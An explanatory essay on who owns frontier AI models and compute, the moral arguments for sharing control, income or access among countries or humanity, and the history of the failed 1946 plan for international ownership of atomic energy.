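# Shared Ownership and Global Governance of AI and Compute

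## Who owns frontier AI and compute today, and what would it mean to share them?

Shared ownership of artificial intelligence (AI) is the proposal that many countries, or humanity as a whole, should own the most advanced AI systems and the hardware they run on. Today a few companies own them, nearly all based in the United States or China. Some supporters want states to build an AI laboratory together and vote on what it does. Others would be satisfied if researchers in cities such as Nairobi could afford time on good chips. A country could gain this access and still have no say over what the leading laboratories build.

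*Frontier AI* means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A company *trains* such a model by adjusting its internal numbers using enormous amounts of text and other data, then runs it to answer users' requests. *AGI*, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do essentially all economically useful cognitive work at least as well as people. Authors differ on how capable a system must be to count as AGI, so a treaty that took effect "at AGI" would need its own definition.

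*Compute* is the specialised chips, data centres and power that companies use to train and run models. Engineers measure a training run in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single steps of arithmetic. A common unit for a stock of chips is the H100-equivalent. *AI Chip Owners*, a set of estimates from the research organisation Epoch AI, divides each chip's peak speed by that of Nvidia's H100, so a Google chip 2.3 times as fast counts as 2.3 H100-equivalents. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts the world total at 17.1 million H100-equivalents and finds that it has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022.

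The computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown a little more slowly of late, multiplying by about 2.5 a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. Even that pace complicates sharing compute. If the world's stock multiplied by 2.5 every year, a country that received a fixed batch of chips under a treaty would have 40% of its original share after one year and 16% after two. To keep its share, it would need a claim on future chips, and therefore on the money and factories that produce them.

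### Control, income and access

If a grandmother leaves a block of flats in trust for her grandchildren, the trustee decides whether to renovate or sell, the grandchildren receive the rent, and the tenants live there. Each has a right in the building that the others lack.

Different parties can hold different rights in AI in the same way. A *control right* is the right to decide what a company or project builds, releases or switches off. An *income right* is the right to a share of the profits. An *access right* is the right to use the models or the compute. Shared ownership means that many states or people hold at least one of these rights, and a proposal for it is hard to assess without knowing which rights they would hold.

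Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models, is a convenient example because it sold shares to the public in November 2026 and had to disclose who holds what. Its seven co-founders hold a single special share through a company they own. According to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, that share carries 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters, while a separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can elect and remove a majority of the board. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) interprets the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. Amazon and Google have large stakes, but their class of shares has economic rights and generally no votes, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Projects Amazon at 14.7%, Google at 13.7%* (2026).

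The Korea Times' *What to know about Anthropic's massive IPO as it breaks records* (2026) puts Anthropic's valuation at $2.01 trillion at the start of trading. One percent of the company therefore cost about $20 billion, and a buyer could not have gained a majority of the votes through ordinary shares, however many they bought. Accounts differ on whether there is any income to share yet. The Korea Times calls the company unprofitable, while Mowshowitz points to positive cash flow of $3.9 billion in the first half of the year and attributes the reported loss of some $80 billion to an accounting revaluation.

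Anthropic's customers get access by contract, on the company's terms. Epoch AI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, each own at most a small part of the compute they use. Anthropic rents mainly from Amazon and Google, and OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. A state that bought into a frontier laboratory would therefore not acquire many chips.

### Owning, regulating and taxing

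A government can steer a company without owning any of it. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on a Tuesday in June 2026. According to ChinaTalk's *Emergency Pod*, the US Department of Commerce then sent the company a private letter restricting access to the model from abroad and by foreign nationals inside the United States. Anthropic had taken the model offline by that Friday. Not all of the letter's terms were public at the time.

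This kind of regulation limits what an owner may do but lets the owner choose among the remaining options. A regulator that can force a model offline usually has no power to order a better one or to reserve a tenth of the chips for African universities. The owner also keeps the profits. A tax gives the government part of the income but leaves the decisions to the company. Neither instrument gives anyone a right to use the models, although a government could use the tax revenue to buy access.

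The Commerce Department could act because Anthropic is an American company. Other governments can set terms for what firms sell on their territory and tax some of what they earn there. *Supply chain* (Brackett, 2026) cites the European Union's AI Act as a law that puts controls on AI applications. But these governments have little control over what a firm in San Francisco trains or what it earns elsewhere.

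Ownership appeals to outsiders because a member of a consortium can vote without being its home government. But the home government still has authority over the asset. An international consortium that owned chips in Texas would still have to obey a letter from the Commerce Department, unless the United States had agreed by treaty to exempt it.

### Who holds what now

The leading American developers are OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. China has the other substantial group, including DeepSeek, but Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the six leading Chinese AI firms together earn about 10% as much AI revenue as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. The writer Dror Poleg charted Epoch's database of notable models and found that the United States and China account for nearly all of the estimated compute used to train frontier models.

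Ownership of chips is even more concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies use much of the world's AI compute for work that has little to do with frontier models. Google and Meta, for instance, use AI chips to choose which advertisements and posts people see. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that the top laboratories use less than half of the total, though their share may grow quickly. Sharing all of the world's AI compute would therefore include many chips used for ordinary business.

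The same companies are spending at a rate few governments could match. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion of capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year before. They forecast a combined $720–740 billion for the whole year: $220 billion at Amazon, $195–205 billion at Google, $170 billion at Microsoft and $135–145 billion at Meta. Most of the quarter's spending went on chips and data centres, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. It also reports that the combined free cash flow of Google, Meta and Amazon, the cash they have left after investment, went from a surplus of $36.4 billion to a deficit of $45.2 billion within a year, so a new co-owner would, for now, have to help fund the build-out.

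Epoch AI estimates from customs and production data that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips made there, which leaves roughly 18% for all other countries. The American share rose from 60–63% in 2022–2024 to 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026, according to Epoch's yearly figures as relayed by Banyan Hill's investment newsletter, *Chart of the Week*. The Chinese figure is less certain than the American one because of smuggling. Epoch's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, which would be about a third of all the compute there.

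The 72% is the share of compute located in the United States, regardless of who owns it. The 71% is the share that five American companies own anywhere in the world, and these companies often build abroad.

Only 32 countries, about a sixth of the UN's membership, host an AI data centre, according to Brookings' *How to bridge the global AI divide* (2026). It puts Africa and Latin America together at 3% of world capacity, though more than a quarter of the world's people live there. Even China has only three of the 60 largest sites, according to *US dominates world's largest AI data centers* (Liang, 2026).

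Further up the supply chain there are even fewer firms, and they are spread across several countries. Nvidia, an American company, designed the chips that provide more than 60% of the world's AI compute, Stanford HAI reports, and TSMC of Taiwan manufactures almost every leading AI chip. ASML of the Netherlands is the only company that sells the extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines needed to print the finest circuits. *Global AI Analysis*, an unsigned online survey, calls that monopoly an irreplaceable chokepoint. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which comes mostly from South Korea. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer* found that this memory had grown to about two-thirds of component cost by the end of 2025.

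China is trying to build its own supply chain around Huawei, with modest results so far. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and thinks the ratio could fall to around 1% by 2028 if Huawei cannot get foreign memory.

Several middle powers, meaning states other than the United States and China with significant wealth, talent or a place in the chip supply chain, host something the two leaders need. But Liu and Turobov (2026) warn in *AI supply chain country report* that neither a headquarters nor a factory is enough by itself to establish that a government is in control. They divide the chain into 137 elements and record where firms have their headquarters and where production takes place. Swiss-based companies have links to nine positions in the chain, while production in Switzerland accounts for one. Vietnam-based companies have links to one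 position, while production in Vietnam accounts for four.

### Global, international, cosmopolitan

*Global governance* is the loosest term in this debate. In its weakest form, it means forums where governments talk. *Reducing Global Imbalances in AI*, a list of recommendations to the G7 group of rich democracies by Bioni, Pigatto and colleagues, names the G7 itself, the G20, the AI summits, UN bodies and the BRICS group, and argues that their overlap leads to inconsistent standards and fatigue. Common standards go a step further, but they have force only where governments or buyers adopt them. Treaties bind the states that join. The strongest form is an organisation with powers of its own, which might inspect data centres, license training runs, or own chips and run a laboratory. States need something close to such an organisation to hold control rights jointly, because a forum cannot own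 a data centre.

An *international* arrangement is one between states, which sign it, vote in it and receive whatever it pays out. *Cosmopolitanism* is the view that every person counts equally in questions of justice, whatever their country. An international arrangement can fall short of this standard. For example, one vote per state gives Iceland, with fewer than 400,000 people, the same weight as India, with more than 1.4 billion, and a dividend paid to governments may never reach the public. Whether people have a claim on AI in the first place is a separate moral question.

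The present distribution also looks more unequal when counted per person. India has 1.6% of world compute, according to a Hindi-language explainer from the news site ABP Live. The United States has 72%, which is nearly two hundred times as much per person. The ratio overstates the gap in access, since an Indian student who uses Claude may well be using chips in the United States. But the Fable 5 letter was a reminder of how quickly that kind of access can end. The letter also distinguished between people by nationality, even when they lived in the same American city, and a cosmopolitan would want a reason for this other than nationality itself.

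Some claims fit neither vocabulary because they come from a people rather than a state or an individual. Brookings notes that Māori in New Zealand have declined to join projects that would bring underrepresented languages into AI, because they distrust what technology companies would do with the knowledge, and that they are developing their own rules for their data.

### What each kind of proposal would share

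Few plans would spread all three rights. Bioni and colleagues ask the G7 for enforceable guarantees of access to compute and models, a shared compute cluster for public-interest research, and a partnership to develop frontier models. The guarantees would leave current ownership unchanged. The cluster would give member states control of one facility, and only the partnership would put states in charge of a frontier model.

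India's proposed Maitri platform would provide only access. It would be voluntary and non-binding, and would help countries share compute, data and models without giving them votes or profits. Digital Watch's *Building Public Interest AI Catalytic Funding for Equitable Compute Access* (2026) reports that Saurabh Garg, the Indian official who chaired the working group behind Maitri, told a session in February 2026 that most countries want agency in AI as well as access. Access may be much cheaper to provide than agency. At the same session, the technology entrepreneur Shikoh Gitau estimated that Africa needs 2.5 million chip-hours a year and can get about 5% of that. Fewer than 300 chips running day and night would supply the full 2.5 million. Her figure presumably reflects what African institutions could use now, and training a frontier model would take far more.

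| Family of proposal | Control | Income | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint project: states build and own frontier AI together | Yes, through members' votes | Usually, often in proportion to investment | Yes |
| Common heritage: an authority manages AI or compute for all | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| International regulator or inspectorate | Only the power to forbid or set conditions | No | No |
| Public shareholdings or a global fund | Little or none | Yes | No |
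| Taxes on AI profits, with transfers abroad | No | Yes, without ownership | No |
| Pooled compute | Over the pool only | No | Yes |
| Guaranteed access to companies' models or chips | No | No | Yes |

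## Does everyone in the world have a claim on AI?

Company charters and government rules determine who holds rights in AI today. The people left out may have a moral claim to some of those rights. Philosophers of justice were debating similar claims to land, oil and money long before anyone made them about AI.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue in *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology* that everyone does have a claim. In their view, advanced technologies belong to the world in the sense that everyone is entitled to benefit materially from them. People must actually receive goods, services or money, not just have a theoretical chance to obtain them. They treat a say in how the technology is run as a separate matter. Their thesis therefore concerns rights to income and access, and someone could accept all of it and still let a single company make every decision. Other authors argue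 for a claim to control as well, which requires different premises.

### What humanity contributed

The argument from contribution begins with training data. In steps, it runs:

1. Frontier models get much of their value from work that very many people did.
2. Developers used this work without asking most of those people or paying them.
3. Whoever earns money from a joint product owes the other contributors a fair return.
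4. Developers therefore owe humanity a return.

The first premise is hard to deny. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh trace AI back to the logic of Leibniz and Boole, and include the teachers, miners and taxpayers who sustain research today. On the second premise, *AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (2026) argues that the scale of AI training has removed any semblance of consent, though it accepts that courts may treat the copying as fair use. It also considers the reply that AI companies give something back, as a fertiliser company does by selling a product that makes farms more productive. But a farmer who cannot afford the fertiliser benefits little from it.

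Robert Nozick, the best-known modern defender of strong property rights, rejected the third premise in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). In his example, your neighbours take turns entertaining the street over a public address system, and you enjoy listening. Nozick thinks you do not owe them a day of entertainment in return, because people cannot put you in debt by giving you benefits you never asked for. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh reply that AI developers, unlike the listener, gather public knowledge on an industrial scale and sell what they make from it. This seems a good answer to the example. They also point out that Nozick was asking what others may *force* you to give, and that a debt of fairness can exist even if nobody may collect it by force. But a state that taxed an AI company or took a stake in it would be collecting by force, so advocates of those policies cannot rely on a debt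 that nobody may enforce.

It is harder to show that everyone has a claim on AI than that very many people do. A programmer who answered thousands of questions on a public forum contributed far more to a coding model than a fisher who has never been online. If returns are shared according to contribution, the fisher may get nothing. Some payment schemes for artists already work this way. *Dream machine* (2026) describes Musical AI, a start-up that raised $4.5 million to calculate how much each input contributed to a model's output and to license it accordingly. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh concede that the argument from contribution may not cover everyone unless humanity also owns some natural resources in common. They answer that nobody can separate all the contributions, so in practice the best approximation is to spread the benefits widely. That answer relies on contributions being hard to measure,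 so it would be weaker if attribution like Musical AI's came to work for large models.

People who accept the argument also disagree about what form the return should take. *Should AI Become an Intergenerational Civil Right?* (2025) compares AI to a public library and argues for access to it. *The Right to AI* (2025) argues for co-ownership of data and participation at every stage of a system's life, which is a control right.

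The philosopher Mathias Risse also argues for collective control. His *Data as Collectively Generated Patterns* (2021) treats data as patterns that people generate together, and rejects the usual comparisons with oil, labour or intellectual property. His *Data as Social Facts* (2023) defends collective ownership of those patterns by drawing on Hugo Grotius, who argued in the seventeenth century that no state could own the high seas. *Brave new world political philosophy and AI* (Cambridge University Press, 2023) proposes collective control as the default, with individual claims to be sorted out afterwards.

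Contributing to AI does not by itself establish a right to control it. Authors write a library's books without gaining a right to run the library, and a royalty would normally settle what they are owed. The comparison with the seas also fails for compute. Grotius argued that the seas should be open to all partly because a ship's passage leaves the sea unchanged for the next ship. Copying a text likewise leaves it intact, but a chip in use for one job is unavailable for another. Contribution therefore supports a claim to income from models or access to them, but gives much weaker support to a claim on data centres.

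### Found things and made things

The case for global sharing is easiest to make for natural resources, because nobody made them. John Rawls proposed a thought experiment in which people choose the rules of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. In 1979, Charles Beitz extended it from a single society to the whole world and asked what people would agree to if they did not know whether they would live above an oilfield. He thought they would refuse to let each country simply keep whatever lay under its soil. *Justice and Natural Resources* (Luper-Foy, 1992) likewise holds that everyone, including future generations, is entitled to an equitable share of the benefits of natural resources.

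In *Eradicating Systemic Poverty*, Pogge turned this kind of argument into a policy, the Global Resources Dividend. Governments would keep control of the resources in their territory but pay a small part of the value of any they used or sold. The money would help people meet their basic needs. A dividend of 1% of global income would have raised more than $450 billion in 2005. A charge of $2 on each barrel of crude oil would have covered over 17% of that and cost drivers about five US cents a gallon. Pogge compares the stake of the poor to preferred stock, which pays its holders but gives them no say in decisions. Amazon's and Google's shares in Anthropic are similar in that respect.

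AI fits this model badly. *Natural Resources*, a paper on what equality demands, uses a definition common in international law, on which natural resources include objects not created by human beings. Oil and the seabed existed before anyone tried to extract or share them, whereas a frontier model exists only because thousands of people built it with other people's money. The objection is that dividing AI as if it had been found treats their work as a natural resource.

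Nozick's case for the makers is that people are entitled to what they produce from materials they acquired justly. He accepted a limit, adapted from John Locke, that nobody may take an unowned thing if doing so leaves others worse off. He gave the example of a medical researcher who synthesises a new drug from readily available materials and refuses to sell it except on his own terms. The researcher stays within the limit because the sick are no worse off than if he had never made the drug, so they have no enforceable claim against him.

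Gabriel and Kasirzadeh retell a similar case from history. In the early 1600s the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, invented obstetric forceps. They kept the instrument secret for more than three generations, and it became common only after a Flemish surgeon published his own version in 1723. The secrecy left no mother worse off than before the invention, but the forceps might have saved many who died. On Nozick's view, their families had no enforceable claim on the Chamberlens. Most people will find that hard to accept, which suggests that a world without the invention is the wrong baseline when sharing would cost the inventor little. Sharing a frontier model would cost much more than describing a pair of forceps, and the claim presumably weakens as the cost rises.

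AI may also fail Nozick's own test, that others be left no worse off. The economists Korinek and Stiglitz, whom Gabriel and Kasirzadeh quote, warn that progress in AI could reverse the gains developing countries have made from joining the world economy. A garment worker who lost her job to automation would be worse off than if nobody had built the technology. Nozick did not think competition alone violated his limit, so he could still reply that she had no right to keep her job, but he could not truthfully tell her that she was no worse off.

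The text used to train models is also hard to classify as either found or made, because other people made it but developers found it already available in enormous quantities. Risse tries to describe this middle category with his idea of collectively generated patterns. The natural resources that go into AI are easier to classify. A version of Pogge's dividend could apply to the minerals in the chips and perhaps to the pollution from generating the power, but once a company had paid it, this argument would give nobody a further claim to the model.

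### Unearned advantage

Another argument sets aside who made what and looks at luck:

1. It is unfair for some people to be much worse off than others through no fault of their own.
2. Much of the gain from AI will go to people who happened to be born in the right country, or who own a company with no serious competitor.
3. People who hold gains they did not earn should share them with those who had worse luck.
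4. Everyone whom luck left behind therefore has a claim to part of the gains from AI.

Gabriel and Kasirzadeh note that a child born in sub-Saharan Africa is fifteen times as likely to die before age five as one born in a high-income country. The argument doesn't depend on how that gap arose, so it avoids disputes about colonial history or the origins of a training set.

The second premise most needs scrutiny. Economists use *rent* to mean the part of a company's return beyond what was needed to make it do the work, and a government can tax pure rent without reducing what the company produces. ASML's lithography monopoly is an obvious place to look for rent. But part of what looks like rent may be the reward for taking a risk, and an outsider would struggle to say how much. Large profits are also still only a forecast for several of the leading developers. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh accept that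 skill and effort can earn a larger share, but they reject the view that the makers may keep everything.

People who accept the first premise, known as luck egalitarians, also have to explain why they single out AI, since sharing unearned wealth from oil or inherited land would do as much good. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh answer that technology affects people's prospects unusually strongly and that cash transfers, which would be fairer, are not happening. These are sensible reasons to start with AI, but they do not show that anyone has a special claim to it. The argument supports a right to income, or to access where that would help more than cash, but it gives no reason to hand over control of AI.

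In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) argue for sharing on grounds that do not depend on who deserves what. They suppose that superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, makes the world vastly richer. If the world economy grew to between 50 and 75 times its 2017 size, even 5% of it could pay every person $40,000 a year. Under those conditions, they say, the important thing is to make sure that at least some of the wealth is shared.

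They also argue that cautious parties should agree in advance to share the gains, as a form of insurance, because nobody knows who will build such a system first and an extra million matters less to a billionaire than to a poor person. This argument depends on real uncertainty about who will win. Most of the world's compute is now in the United States, so American leaders have less reason to agree to share than they had when the paper came out, and countries that expect to lose have little to offer in return.

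### Do duties of justice stop at the border?

Many philosophers accept something like the argument from luck within a country but reject it between countries. Rawls, the central figure among them, held that inequalities within a society are just only if they benefit the worst-off group, a rule known as the *difference principle*. In *An Egalitarian Law of Peoples*, Pogge contrasts two ways of extending Rawls's approach to the whole world. Beitz and others include everyone in the world in a single thought experiment, whereas Rawls used one to settle the principles of each society and then a second to settle how societies should treat one another.

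In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), Rawls has representatives of different peoples agree on a duty to help societies too poor or disorganised to run decent institutions. The duty ends once they can. He gives the example of two equally rich countries, one of which saves and industrialises while the other prefers a slower, pastoral life. Some decades later the first is twice as rich, and Rawls thinks it would be wrong to tax it for the benefit of the second. An opponent of sharing AI could say the same of a country that spent forty years building universities and chip factories while its neighbour spent the money on other things.

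Thomas Nagel gives a different reason for limiting claims of justice to people within a state in "The Problem of Global Justice" (2005). He argues that a state forces its citizens to obey laws made in their name, so they are in some sense responsible for those laws. The state therefore owes them a justification for the inequalities that result. No institution has that relationship with everyone on Earth. People who don't share a state owe each other only a humanitarian minimum, which is a duty to help those who face starvation or early death from preventable disease. On this view, an American nurse may have a claim of justice on what her government does with AI wealth, while an equally poor nurse in Malawi has only a claim to be kept from destitution.

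Nagel's view has an odd consequence for shared ownership. If governments created an AI authority that could bind people everywhere and acted in their name, it would owe them the justification that nobody owes them now. The authority would create claims of justice instead of satisfying existing ones.

Pogge's main reply is that rich countries are already deeply involved in global poverty. He says that if we discovered very poor people on Venus and left them alone, we would be failing to help them but not harming them. The poor on Earth, he argues, live under rules of trade, lending and property that richer states control, and these rules foreseeably keep many of them poor. He therefore appeals to a duty not to harm, which Rawls and Nagel also recognise. His reply is strong wherever someone can identify a rule and show the harm it causes. In AI, rules such as export controls and patents are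 easy to identify, but most of the harm has yet to happen, and poverty in countries such as Malawi began long before the chip boom.

Even state-centred theories give everyone some claim. *International liberalism and distributive justice* (Beitz 1999) describes a "social liberalism" that takes the nation-state as basic but still supports transfers large enough for societies to sustain their own just institutions. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights gives everyone a right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits, though the same article protects authors' interests in what they produce. If AI became the best feasible way to provide basic medicine or schooling, people without either would have a strong claim to AI access. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh think most uses of AI do not meet that condition yet, and they accept that the claim ends once basic needs are met.

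### Imposed risk

The statist objections have less force against an argument about danger:

1. Building superintelligent AI would expose everyone alive to some risk of catastrophe, possibly extinction.
2. Most of them have not agreed to it.
3. People who impose a grave risk on others without their consent owe them compensation, a say over the risk, or both.
4. The builders therefore owe everyone one or both of these.

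Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI. She would share the risk, so fairness requires that she also share the benefits if things go well. Nobody could compensate her after an extinction, so the compensation has to come from the good outcomes. Her claim doesn't depend on a theory of global equality, because on almost any view people have a duty not to endanger foreigners, and even Nozick devoted a chapter to risk and compensation. Her claim is also as large as anyone else's, because she too could lose her life. The fisher, who received little when returns followed contributions, therefore has the same claim as the programmer.

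How much anyone is owed depends on the size of the risk, which experts dispute. Bostrom and colleagues assume superintelligence without trying to show that it is likely. They also warn that charging innovators for the risks they create, without crediting them for benefits they cannot charge for, could discourage useful work. The argument applies only to dangerous systems, so it does not cover a chip that selects advertisements.

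Compensation also assumes that the girl in Azerbaijan would take the deal, and some people would refuse a gamble with their children's lives at any price. They need a say, though not a personal veto, since somebody among eight billion people will object to everything. Road safety suggests a model, because pedestrians endangered by drivers vote for a legislature that sets speed limits and requires insurance, without owning shares in the cars. The girl has no such legislature, because nobody who represents her can set limits on a laboratory in San Francisco. The argument from risk therefore supports an income right, as compensation, and a narrow control right to forbid or set conditions. An international regulator could exercise that control without owning anything.

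A broader version gives a say to anyone whom AI *affects*. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal (2025) observe that AI affects everyone and conclude that its development should arguably be under democratic control. But American interest rates also affect nearly everyone, and few people think that Brazilians should vote on them. Erman and Furendal acknowledge that the answer depends on why we value democracy.

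### Living at someone else's mercy

A slave with a kind master may never feel the whip, but the master could change his mind tomorrow. Republican philosophers such as Philip Pettit call this condition *domination*: another party can interfere in your life at will and does not have to answer to you. The corresponding argument about AI is:

1. Nobody should live under domination if there is a feasible way to avoid it.
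2. Whoever holds sufficiently advanced AI will be able to interfere at will in the lives of people who depend on it or cannot resist it.
3. Those people should therefore have a share of control, or some way to do without the holder.

The second premise is partly a forecast. The foreign users who lost Fable 5 had no vote for the government behind the letter, but they could still use OpenAI, Google or DeepSeek, so hardly anyone had power over them. Bostrom and colleagues describe how that could change. The first developer of superintelligence might gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, and automated security forces could let a regime survive without wide public support. They add that most people would rather have certain power over their own life than a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. That preference is a reason to spread power even if one distrusts every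 theory of justice above.

Money does little to answer this argument, because a person who lives on a monthly dividend from an AI company depends on that company more than before. Access helps only if the owner cannot withdraw it, so a copy of a model on a country's own servers protects the country better than a subscription does. Of the four arguments, this one most strongly supports a control right over compute as well as models, because anyone who can switch off the data centre can stop the copy from running.

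Good behaviour by the owners would not be enough either. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance*, Erman and Furendal (2024) argue that governance is legitimate only if it meets a democratic minimum, however good its results. They find that much of existing global AI governance lacks important properties that legitimacy requires. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they accept that companies may strengthen transparency and accountability but conclude that companies lack the right kind of authority to make the system democratic.

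Giving every government a seat would not necessarily free every person. A dictator's vote does nothing for the people he rules, and AI he gained through a treaty might help him watch them. The political theorist Landemore, a leading designer of citizens' assemblies for decisions about technology, wants to include the public directly (*How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*). An international owner could dominate people too. If one authority held every frontier data centre, anyone it mistreated would have nowhere else to go, which was part of Kant's worry about a world state. Several independent owners could therefore satisfy the argument as well as a single shared owner could, provided outsiders could hold them to account or take their business elsewhere.

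## Why did the plan for international ownership of atomic energy fail?

In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that a single international body own or manage the world's uranium and every plant that could make bomb material. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) describes this as a rare moment when influential people in a state with a technological monopoly seriously considered giving it up.

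The idea came from five consultants to the State Department. David Lilienthal chaired the Tennessee Valley Authority, a public power agency, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer had led the laboratory that designed the bomb. The other three were executives at New Jersey Bell, Monsanto and General Electric. Most people at the time wanted to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to check that countries obeyed. After seven weeks, the consultants concluded that this would not work. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which presents their conclusions, is better known as *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, after Lilienthal and Dean Acheson, the official whose committee had commissioned it.

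### Why inspection alone would fail

A country takes mostly the same steps to produce nuclear power as it does to build a bomb. It mines and refines uranium, then either separates out uranium-235, the rare form that bombs need, or makes plutonium in a reactor. If a treaty permits power but forbids bombs, an inspector at one of these plants has to work out how the owner intends to use the product.

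Barnard and colleagues cited an estimate that a single plant for separating uranium would need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank and keep track of where scientists worked. The group doubted that able people would want such a job, and thought it might attract the kind of man who had once joined Prohibition squads. Inspectors who did no research of their own would also fall behind, and could not search intelligently for a factory that worked on a principle they had never heard of. Each government would suspect its rivals of cheating, which would give it a reason to cheat too.

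### How ownership would give warning

The consultants' alternative depended on uranium being the only natural material that can sustain a chain reaction, and on rich deposits occurring in relatively few places. Thorium can also be turned into bomb material, but only with a good deal of uranium to start the process. An Atomic Development Authority under the UN would therefore own the world's uranium and thorium, or control them through leases. It would run the mines, the refineries and the plants that made plutonium or uranium-235, and do all research on atomic explosives.

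Nobody else could lawfully do any of this, so inspectors would no longer have to judge anyone's intentions. If another party opened a uranium mine, the mine would be a "red light" and reason enough to act, whatever its owner planned to do with the ore.

Countries and companies would keep the safer work, such as using radioactive tracers in medicine, running small research reactors and eventually building some power stations. The Authority would lease them "denatured" fuel, which it had mixed with another form of the same element that was supposed to make it useless for bombs. The Authority would still own the fuel, and the lease would give its staff a right to visit the reactors.

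Of the three ownership rights, the plan dealt mainly with control. The Authority would have complete control over dangerous activities, and other users would get access through leases. Income was secondary. The Authority's charter would have to settle how to compensate mine owners and what to charge for power, but nobody would receive a dividend.

An owner without an army also had to worry that a government would seize its plants or stockpiles. The consultants admitted that UN guards could be little more than a token, so they wanted to spread the plants and stockpiles among countries. If one government seized the plant on its territory, its rivals would have similar plants on theirs. According to *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report*, the seizure would immediately warn other countries of the danger, and the government responsible would need a year or more to make enough bombs to affect a war. The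 others could use that time to defend themselves, if necessary by making bombs too.

AI would not offer the same delay. A government that seized a data centre with a frontier model on its machines could presumably use the model the same day. It would also be harder to make unlicensed operation a clear warning, since so many AI chips do ordinary commercial work.

### What Baruch changed

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier, to present the American proposal to the new UN Atomic Energy Commission, largely because Congress and conservatives found him acceptable. Zaidi and Dafoe report that Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for the consultants. In his speech of 14 June, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he kept the Authority they had proposed but asked for it to have "managerial control or ownership" of dangerous activities. Zaidi and Dafoe interpret this as moving mining and refining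 towards private industry. If so, a mining company might have kept its right to the income while the Authority decided what happened to the ore.

Baruch's most famous addition was a set of penalties, fixed in advance for offences such as seizing one of the Authority's plants, that no country could block. Under the UN Charter, each of the five great powers could veto action against itself or an ally. The consultants had relied on openness and cooperation, according to Los Alamos National Laboratory's account of the two plans. According to Time's 1946 report *International Faces to the Sun*, the speech was warmly received in public, but delegates complained privately that the veto clause was "unrealistic".

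Baruch also proposed that the United States stop making bombs and dispose of its stock only after the control system was working and the punishments were in place. A survey of uranium deposits, including Soviet ones, would come early in the process. Zaidi and Dafoe call this sequence a hidden American veto, because the United States could have learned where the Soviet ore was and then abandoned the plan with its bombs intact.

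Baruch probably gets too much of the blame for the plan's failure. The consultants had also made raw materials the Authority's first job. Acheson's covering letter noted that their plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began work, and the consultants assured readers that the country would still be ahead if the plan collapsed halfway through. But they left most of the timetable to negotiation, whereas Baruch made his conditions part of the opening offer.

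### The Soviet reply and the vote

Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, responded on 19 June with a proposal that reversed the order and included no international owner. Countries would first agree never to make or use atomic weapons, and would destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each country would punish violations under its own laws. One UN committee would organise the exchange of scientific information and another would monitor compliance. Both would be under the Security Council, where the veto would still apply.

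Only the United States had any bombs to destroy, so under Moscow's offer it would have given up its advantage before knowing whether anyone else was complying. American officials found this unacceptable. Zaidi and Dafoe report that historians think Moscow expected a refusal and made the offer for propaganda, and perhaps to learn more about the American programme.

In December 1946, ten members of the commission voted for the American plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. Observers saw the abstentions as effectively a veto, because the commission could only make proposals to the Security Council, and an authority meant to own all the world's uranium could hardly work without the Soviet Union.

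Under a version of the treaty described in Columbia Journalism School's *1946*, the Atomic Energy Commission would have decided when each stage was complete. The Soviet Union would therefore have been agreeing to let a body that had just outvoted it decide when the United States had to give up its bombs.

### Explaining the failure

The easiest explanation to document is that the plan was poorly drafted. The consultants hoped that denaturing would make fuel safe to lease, but other scientists criticised the idea at once. Twelve days after the plan became public, a State Department press release (1946) announced that leading bomb scientists had already met to assess how much safety denaturing offered. Later experience has not supported the consultants' hopes. The plan also left out what would happen to existing bombs.

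The argument over the veto may have been unnecessary. Henry Wallace, the American commerce secretary, pointed out that if a country broke the treaty, the others would be free to respond however they chose, including by war, and a veto in the Security Council could not stop them. But Baruch had told Americans that removing the veto over punishments was vital, which left him little room to drop the demand.

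Better drafting would have removed these distractions, but it would not have made either government want the agreement. General Leslie Groves, who had run the American bomb project, usually said that the Soviet Union would need twenty years to build a bomb, but it needed four. Many officials shared some of his confidence. Baruch's team expected the United States to stay ahead for decades, so they preferred no agreement to one that made larger concessions.

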